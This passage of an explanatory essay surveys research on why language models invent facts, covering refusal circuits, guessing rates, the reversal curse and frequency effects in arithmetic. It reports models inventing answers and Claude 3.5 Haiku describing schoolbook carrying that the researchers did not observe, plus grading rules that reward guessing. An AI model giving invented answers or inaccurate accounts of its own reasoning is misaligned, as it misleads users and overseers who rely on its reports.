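The team then turned up the features in the chat version of the smaller model, which Google had trained to decline some questions. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It declined far fewer when the team removed that feature's direction from the weights. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown instead of declining as it normally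 did. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

The features also influence recall. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the attention heads that extract answers draw less on the name, even when the name was known.

Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, so training on text had already produced a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. Chat training seems to have connected that distinction to refusals.

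### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the route from Dallas to Austin, found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does something similar:

1. **Refusal is the default.** The format of a conversation with an assistant activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. **An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place.** When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, features for unknown names add to the "can't answer" features, and the model apologises that it has no record of him.
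3. **A familiar name switches it off.** The name Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The researchers tested this by turning up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same circuit can fail. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the features for known people and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less famous researcher.

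Co-occurrence is a good explanation for which paper the model named, since Karpathy and the paper both have strong links to deep learning. It doesn't explain why the model answered at all. The model recognised Karpathy's name, which weakened the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper he had written.

The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Increasing the activity of the unknown-name features didn't make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the successful interventions were much stronger than the features' normal activity.

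A model can also recognise a name without having correct facts about it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes a case in which the model, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the recognition features still worked in that case.

Models carry some information about whether a particular answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma chat model that was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. The feature's activity before the answer would distinguish a question the model got wrong from one it got right about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

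### Familiarity as a kind of frequency

How often a name appears in the training text could still explain both why the model lacks a fact and whether it answers. Michael Jordan's name is familiar to the model because it appears there so often, and Michael Batkin's is unfamiliar because it appears there rarely, if at all.

Whether a model answers a question about a person probably depends largely on how often the name appeared in its training data, while whether it answers correctly depends on how often the fact appeared. If so, invention should be most common for little-known facts about well-known people. A simpler explanation, in which only the frequency of the name matters, predicts that errors decline steadily as people become more famous. Karpathy's case fits the first explanation, but it is a single example. A proper test would require counting how often both the name and the fact appeared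 for many people.

Even two counts can't explain why Haiku responded to Batkin's name in two ways. When the researchers gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the conversation format, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". In the conversation format, it apologised. The network and the number of times the name appeared in its training data were the same in both cases. Only the format differed, and later training had linked the conversation format to refusal.

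That link may also count as a learned association, but it makes the decision about whether to answer depend on the conversation format and a signal for whether a name is familiar.

### Why some models guess more than others

If later training largely decides whether a model answers, models with similar knowledge could differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures knowledge and guessing separately. Its test has 3,000 questions, and the guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

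wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 24 wrong answers and declines 16, a guessing rate of 60%. The second gives 4 wrong answers and declines 36, a rate of 10%. Both have the same accuracy, but the first gives users six times as many false answers.

Real models also differ widely. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the previous version in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

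A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. On version 1.1, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% incorrectly, less than a quarter of Fable's share of wrong answers.

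Successive models from one developer are more informative, because their knowledge is often similar. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's guessing rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 55% and 56% in Artificial Analysis' listing. Artificial Analysis also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by only 4 points.

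The models guessed less, and changes in later training are a much more likely cause than the relevant facts becoming more frequent in the training text. More frequent facts should also have raised accuracy substantially, but in Google's case accuracy didn't rise at all. These figures don't show what the developers changed.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had a reason to train models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way.

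They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same guess would lose 8 points on average (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9). This explanation of why guessing persists is plausible, but it rests on an analysis of grading rules. An experiment that trained otherwise identical models under different rules would be better evidence.

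Some tests now discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the firm's main index and a low guessing rate another 5%. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 40 of 100 questions. If it guesses on all 40 and gets four right, it gains 0.4 index points for accuracy but loses 5 for guessing, because it answered the other 36 wrongly instead of declining to answer.

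A model can achieve a low guessing rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate alone is not a sign of good judgement. In an earlier listing by Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%.

For invented biographies, the data claim holds for much of what a model fails to recall, and it is fair to say that the model fills the gap with likely words. Neither point explains why one model answers where another with similar knowledge declines. The mechanism claim fails for Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because researchers could switch these models between refusal and invention by changing a signal for whether a name is familiar. The limit claim also fails. No training text lists the people about whom Gemma 2 can recall facts, but the model's activations carry that information, and chat training led the model to use it.

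## A fact that can be recalled in one direction only

GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when researchers asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it could not name him. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that learns "A is B" from its training text does not automatically learn "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal also needs the inverse relation. In this example, "mother" has to become "son".

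Co-occurrence explanations sometimes rely on which words appear together and sometimes on which words follow one another. The difference hardly matters for a wrong nationality or an invented biography, but the two kinds of explanation predict different results for the reversal curse.

### Invented celebrities and real ones

To control what the model had read, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3, which means that they trained the finished model further, on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings. Other facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked about the one-way facts in new wordings. The largest GPT-3 model gave these shares of correct answers:

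| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly an effect of the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. On the reversed questions, which gave the description and asked for the name, twelve statistical tests across four model sizes found no difference between the probability the models assigned to the correct name and to a random name from the same set.

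The second experiment used real people. When asked about 1,000 popular celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs, even though one success in ten attempts was enough to count. This evidence is weaker because the list contained only parents that GPT-4 had already named, and because OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, also did much better at naming parents than children.

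More recent models show a smaller gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting only facts that a model could complete in their original context. All but one of the models did worse when the question reversed the order of the article. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts in the article's order and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason before answering cut the difference from 9 points to 2. The web probably states many of these facts in both orders, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models have learned to reverse facts.

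### The same count in both directions

The number of passages that mention both Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the same whichever name you start from. If a model stored only how strongly two names are associated, it should therefore recall each name equally well when given the other.

The co-occurrence explanation still fails if the model divides the shared count by how often the prompted name occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cruise appears in 1,000,000 passages, Pfeiffer in 500, and both in 400. Pfeiffer then appears in 0.04% of Cruise's passages, while Cruise appears in 80% of hers. The explanation would now predict that the son is much easier to recall than the mother, which is further from the actual result. In the fine-tuning text, each invented name always came with its own description, so this ratio was equal in both directions, yet accuracy was 96.7% one way and 0.1%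 the other.

An account based on word order predicts the asymmetry. An n-gram model trained on "the actor is british" can continue "the actor is", but it has no count for what follows "british". Marcus's claim that models learn which words predict which other words is also about order, so the reversal curse fits it well. But GPT-3 answered questions in wordings it had not been trained on, so the link it learned can't be a literal word sequence, even though it worked in only one direction.

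Order also seems to matter in the first stage of training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated how much individual training passages affected the answers of models with up to 52 billion weights. According to Berglund and colleagues, it found that passages that stated the fact in the same order as the question had far more influence than passages that stated it in the opposite order. The opposite-order passages seemed only to make the words of the answer more likely in general. The estimates depend on approximations, but they come from ordinary training text rather than invented facts.

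### A link written one way

Recall starts from the model's representation of the subject, as the Shearer case showed. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the representation of A so that it carries information about B. That training step doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B, so the representation of B need not change.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer. Suppose it learns that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. This simplified table, with invented values, shows how much each name in the prompt adds to the score of each possible answer:

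| Possible answer | Alice in prompt | Carol in prompt | Bob in prompt | Dan in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training fills the lower left of the table and leaves the upper right without any information about who is married to whom. When someone asks for Bob's wife, the theorem gives

score(Alice) − score(Carol) = 0

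This matches the GPT-3 result, in which the right name was no more likely than a random one. The proof holds the attention weights fixed and gives every name a separate input, so it illustrates the explanation but does not establish it for large models.

The model might instead have failed to learn that "father" and "son" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of order by training small models from scratch on artificial families. After reading "A is the father of B", a model can answer "Who is the son of A?" only if it knows the inverse relation, but the question keeps the original order, from A to B. Accuracy on such questions exceeded 95% in the best settings. Accuracy was far lower on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation as the training sentence but reverses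 the order, so the models struggled to recall facts in reverse even though they had learned the inverse relation.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a related explanation. A transformer represents a person in its early layers when the name is in the prompt and in its later layers when the name is the answer, and they argue that nothing connects the two representations. They trained standard transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. When each person or thing had its own single symbol, the models ranked the correct answers to the untrained reversals highly, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the correct answer always ranked first. When names consisted of two tokens that other names shared, accuracy fell to zero. A redesigned network that predicted representations instead of words could learn reversal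 from such names, but Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network those representations were.

### Reversing a fact in the prompt

Models have little trouble reversing a fact that is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues included each invented statement in GPT-3's prompt and asked for the fact in the other direction. Accuracy was 100% for every model size in both directions, except for 96.7% in one test of the smallest model. Attention can copy a name from earlier in the prompt whether it came before or after the description, so the model doesn't need a stored link between them. Because a model could pass this test by copying, success is only weak evidence of logical deduction.

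The same point applies to multiple-choice results. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list. They conclude that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it. But a list puts the right name in the prompt. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can start from the option "Oasis" and recall the club in the familiar direction. Reasoning before answering could help in the same way, by producing candidate names to check, although Calderon and colleagues think it mainly helps the model reach the stored fact.

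### Training that removes the effect

The most direct remedy is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary and reversed text, keeping the words within names in their normal order. This greatly improved results on reversal tasks. Zhu and colleagues found almost no gap between the two directions for people's jobs, which their training text stated in both orders.

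Other methods hide words and train the model to restore them from the text on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. *DiffER* (2026) still found reversal errors in diffusion language models, which restore hidden words throughout a text, and traced some of these errors to names that the model had split into parts.

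Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such training changes. When trained with hidden words, BERT-Large reversed 86.4% of the held-out facts about invented celebrities, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 reversed 45.0%. Both scores fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, so that the model never had to predict it. The models appeared to store a fact and its reverse separately. A probe couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact, though it could detect only linear relationships. Training on hidden words thus seems to add a second link rather than make the first one work in both directions.

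Ma and colleagues came closer to real reversal. They added statements that carry no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". In their one-layer model, these statements make each name raise its own score. Consider only Alice and Bob, with 1 for each link that training requires:

| Possible answer | Alice in prompt | Bob in prompt |
|---|---|---|
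| Alice | 1 | ? |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

Training tends towards the simplest weights that fit the examples. The simplest way to complete this table is with another 1, which makes both rows the same and adds the link from Bob to Alice, although no example stated it. In a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion weights, accuracy on reversed questions about 100 couples rose from zero to about 50%. It was nearly 100% for one-token names and 10% for three-token names. Some errors came from a shortcut in which the model answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

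### Co-occurrence and factual association

The form of the training text may determine whether a model learns a narrow link or a more flexible one. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested this with invented countries, capitals and animals. One set of texts stated each fact directly, in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other stated it indirectly. For example, a passage might give three cities different colours and then say that the capital of Andoria is green, so the reader has to work out which city that is.

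They then checked whether the fine-tuned models took account of the word "not":

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

After direct statements, the ratio was close to 1, so "not" made almost no difference. After indirect passages, the models strongly preferred the true statement. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also differed in what they could do with the facts:

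| Task | Direct statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning that uses the fact | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Question that combines two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

To find where the knowledge was stored, Zhang and colleagues reset the weights of successive layers to their values before fine-tuning. In models fine-tuned on direct statements, answers to simple questions depended on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. In models fine-tuned on indirect passages, both depended on the lowest third. They call the knowledge in the middle layers co-occurrence and the knowledge in the lowest third factual association.

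This division of layers isn't fixed. When the team trained only the lowest third on direct statements, accuracy on combined questions was 40.5%, hardly better than before, presumably because those layers learned the simple link too. When they trained all the layers, reset the upper two thirds and trained again, accuracy rose to 51.2%.

"Co-occurrence" is a misleading name for what the middle layers hold. Zhang and colleagues define it by which words appear in a passage, regardless of order, so that kind of knowledge should work equally well for reversed questions. Their finding is better described as a one-way link from a country and the word "capital" to a city. The indirect passages may not have removed co-occurrence either. If the wrong cities vary at random, the right city still shares more passages with its country than any other city does. The best evidence for a second kind of knowledge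 is therefore how the models could use it.

Varied wording alone isn't enough to make a fact recallable in both directions. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained very small transformers on pairs of tokens placed in up to ten kinds of artificial context. In some set-ups, models that saw a pair in too few contexts never learned to recall it in new ones, however long they trained. But Zhang and colleagues used ten wordings for each direct statement, and Berglund and colleagues used thirty. This variety helped with new phrasings of the same question but didn't make the facts reliably reversible.

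The data claim fails for the reversal curse if it counts only which names appear together, but largely holds if it also counts their order. The reversal curse gives the mechanism claim some of its best support, since many stored facts behave like one-way associations. The mechanism claim still doesn't hold for everything a model computes, because Zhu and colleagues' models applied inverse relations to facts whose inverses they had never read. The limit claim was right about GPT-3 after ordinary fine-tuning, but Ma and colleagues' model recovered about half of the reversed facts without training on any of them.

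## Errors on rare numbers and rare sentences

A model that has read a fact in only one direction may lack what it needs to recall it in the other. Arithmetic is different, because the answer to 23 × 18 follows from the two numbers. A model with a general method for multiplication should do about as well with 23 as with 24. Two groups of academics gave models such tasks, each with one right answer that can be worked out without having been read, and found that accuracy still depended on what is common in ordinary text.

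### Frequent numbers and rare ones

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested three open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text. They counted how often each whole number appears in it, and how often two numbers appear within five words of each other. Then they asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples. The first number was always below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. For each task they calculated

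performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The largest model, GPT-J, had these results with two solved examples in the prompt. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by frequency of first number | Gap by frequency of both numbers together | Gap by frequency of first number with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
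| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

Even the rarer numbers in the test appear in the Pile millions of times, so GPT-J had seen all of them often.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason would not do much worse on less frequent numbers. But they make no causal claim, and frequent numbers differ from rare ones in other ways. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so a schoolchild would probably do better with 20 than with 83. The contrast between 23 and 24 is harder to dismiss, because they are almost the same size, yet GPT-J's accuracy on them differed by more than 20 points. The gap between frequent and rare numbers disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, once the prompt included eight examples.

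People show frequency effects too. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built from Dutch word puzzles, familiar answers were easier for both models and humans. A model that does better on familiar answers could still be using a general method, as could the pupil who has trouble with 7s and 8s.

### A cipher with a likely or an unlikely answer

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Counting back through the alphabet decodes any message, whether or not it makes sense. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

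They had predicted this from Bayes' rule. A model that picks the most probable output for a given input is in effect looking for the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the sentence is on its own. A perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a fit of zero, so the second factor would make no difference. A neural network's estimates are rarely that exact, so the network can choose a likelier sentence over one that fits better.

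In one test, the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence, so that people's names were "chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour "chanted" by 50 to 1, but "changed" is 500 times as likely in that sentence. "Changed" is then ten times as likely overall. If the model read the letters more accurately and they favoured "chanted" by 5,000 to 1, "chanted" would be ten times as likely as "changed".

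This mistake supports the data claim but fits poorly with the mechanism claim. GPT-4 correctly decoded all but one letter of the sentence from a string that looks like nonsense. To do that, it needed some mapping from coded letters to plain ones, which associations between English words don't provide.

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and it is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. Given a message with a shift of 10, GPT-4 once produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. It seems to have learned three ciphers without learning how to shift by any given number. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it too did best at 13.

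McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for language models, not impossible. In most of their tests, they asked for an answer without any written working.

### Many small rules for one subtraction

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open models, including GPT-J. To find the components that affected the answer, they took arithmetic problems that the models solved correctly, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one internal activation at a time with its value from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when every other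 component was held at its average activation.

An MLP layer consists of thousands of units called neurons, and about 200 in each of these layers were enough for the arithmetic. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to remainders, such as whether the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules a "bag of heuristics" because they work side by side in no particular order.

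This example with invented rules and strengths shows how such a collection can solve 226 − 68:

| Rule | 154 | 158 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The answer is between 130 and 160 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer leaves remainder 8 when divided by 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
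| **Total** | **2.3** | **3.2** | **1.9** | **2.4** |

The correct answer, 158, has the highest total, although no rule mentions 226, 68 or 158. The model can apply every rule without first computing the answer, because a rough subtraction is enough for the ranges and the last digits, 6 and 8, are enough for the remainder after dividing by 10. Without the third rule, 158 would tie with 154, and without the second, it would tie with 178.

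The researchers ran two experiments like this on the real models. In the first, they switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on sums to which the rule applied, and fell less on other sums. In the second, they switched off a different set of neurons for each sum, choosing those whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

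A model that stored each sum separately would be unlikely to behave this way. Removing one neuron pattern would damage whichever sums happened to be stored there, not all the sums with answers in a certain range. But the labels depend partly on which kinds of rule the researchers looked for, and on how much a neuron's most active sums had to overlap with the sums a rule covers for the neuron to count as following it. The models also treat numbers up to some limit as single tokens, and a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

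### Two accounts of 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. The features for "6 plus 9" were also active in texts that contained no written sum but in which the next number depended on one, so the model had not tied them to particular phrases. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers observed.

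In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a more unified method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama 3.1 model. They found that the activations for a number lie close to a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles. Position along the line reflects the number's size. Each circle is like a dial on which positions repeat after 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On a dial with T positions, the number n sits at the angle

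θ = 2πn / T

To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles. On the dial with ten positions, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths, so together they make one and a half turns and end at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the dial with 100 positions, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, which is 95. The marks on that dial are close together, so a slight error might give 94 or 96, and the ten-position dial can correct the last digit.

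A network holds each angle as a sine and a cosine, and these can be combined with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(θ₁ + θ₂) = cos θ₁ · cos θ₂ − sin θ₁ · sin θ₂

Kantamneni and Tegmark used interventions to show that the helix affects the answer, and they found components whose output matched the helix for the sum. They could not isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines, so the model's use of the identity remains a hypothesis.

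In all three studies, the model combines information about the size of the answer with information about its remainder. It does this without working through the columns from right to left, and it doesn't need to have stored the whole sum. Haiku still uses a memorised fact, "6 plus 9 ends in 5", but that fact applies to every sum with those last digits.

The two teams disagree about whether the models use an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say that periodic features are only part of the mechanism and that the models have no single robust procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that one geometrical method accounts for most of the mechanism. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. They may be describing the same neurons at two levels. A neuron that responds to the ten-position dial would be active for every tenth answer, which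 would look like a remainder rule. A neuron that responds to the straight line would look like a range rule. To settle this, researchers would have to check whether the neurons' strengths follow the regular pattern expected from the dials or vary from number to number.

### Frequency effects without stored sums

Small rules could produce the gap that Razeghi and colleagues found without any stored sums, although they suggested memorisation as a plausible cause. During training, every text that requires calculating with 24 adjusts the weights that encode 24 and the neurons that respond to it. If 23 comes up less often, the same rules may respond to it less reliably. Suppose that, with a rarer first number in the table above, the second rule contributed nothing and the third contributed only 0.4 to each number ending in 8. The totals would then be 1.5 for 154 and 1.9 for both 158 and 178, and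 the model could easily give the wrong answer.

Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of errors fits this idea. They compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. In the wrong ones, the relevant neurons together raised the score of the correct answer slightly less. There were more of these neurons on average, so a shortage of rules was not the problem. The researchers didn't check whether the numbers in the failed sums were rare.

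If the model looks up stored sums, accuracy should depend on how often the particular sum appeared, whereas if it relies on weak rules, the frequency of each number on its own should matter more. The gaps for GPT-J are mixed evidence. In multiplication with two examples, counting both numbers together hardly increased the gap, from 77.6 to 79.3 points. In addition with 16 examples, it increased the gap from 16.4 to 27.3, and counting the first number with the answer raised it to 31.0. The addition result is still weak evidence for lookup, because a pair's count also reflects how common the second number is, and two numbers can appear within five words of each other without anyone adding them.

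Neither study shows a link between how often numbers appear in the training text and how strong the rules are. Razeghi and colleagues counted the numbers but did not look inside the network, and Nikankin and colleagues did not compare the rules they found there with those counts. Both studies used GPT-J, whose training text is public, so researchers could make the comparison. They would have to match rare and frequent numbers for size and roundness. To show that frequency is the cause, they would also need to train models on texts altered to change how often certain numbers appear.

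### After models began to write out their working

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early model trained to write out a chain of intermediate steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it many of the same tasks in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It was almost as accurate on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had been on likely ones, but the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely messages was no smaller than GPT-4's.

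The differences between common and rare versions of a task mostly disappeared with o1. GPT-4 and the other older models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. Some differences returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much more accurate at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote far longer chains of thought for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was about the same.

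McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect remained when the model wrote out its working. Each intermediate step is itself generated text, so likely words may still have an advantage there. The model may also favour chains of steps that lead to a plausible answer. Written working would then help by breaking a hard decoding problem into easy ones, but the effect would persist because a probabilistic predictor still solves each one.

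The older models in the first study were more often right about the length of a list when it was a multiple of ten, and round numbers are common in text. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 205 models count strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between. Every model whose limit they could determine counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Written reasoning often doesn't help models count. Across 77 models that they could run with and without reasoning, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Some models' limits rose or fell a lot.

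Their explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the text. "Forty so far" is useless when nothing distinguishes the fortieth item from the forty-first. Three models they tested went well beyond their counting limits on long chains of steps where the current value had a name.

Past the limit, wrong answers were often round numbers, as a co-occurrence explanation would predict. But in six open models, a probe could read the running count from the activations, and in the early layers its rounded estimate was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time. When Dai and Fan replaced the activations for the last few items with those from another string, the count from that string carried over. These models do keep a count, and they fail because beyond a certain length it no longer reaches the output accurately. Frequency may then influence which number they guess.

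### Changed numbers and repeated questions

Another way to detect reliance on familiar text is to change a familiar problem. Leading models now correctly answer more than 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) argues that such scores can conceal memorised solution templates, and describes several tests that would expose them. GSM-Symbolic puts new numbers into the same problems, a companion test adds irrelevant numbers, and GSM-Ranges makes the numbers much larger.

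A model may score lower on the changed problems because it memorised the originals, but also because larger numbers are harder to calculate with, or because an irrelevant number can mislead even someone who has never seen the problem. Wrong answers are more informative than the score, because a model that gives the answer to the original problem has probably relied on the familiar version. The same check works for a famous riddle with one detail altered so that the usual answer no longer fits. McCoy and colleagues' test with the "chanted" sentence is a controlled experiment of this kind, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the likelier sentence more often than they gave the correct one.

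Faulty tests can also make models look less reliable than they are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that bad questions and wrong labels caused most of the apparent errors on most of the benchmarks it examined. Almost every model still made mistakes on the corrected versions of every benchmark except the simplest sets of arithmetic problems.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the other three questions in a family change the wording, objects or layout of the first. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single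 attempt. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Occasional random errors could cause a drop like this even if unfamiliar wording had no effect. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get four in a row right 89% of the time, but sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. To attribute the drop to rare wording, one would have to show that the model repeatedly fails on the same variants and that those variants are less common in text. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

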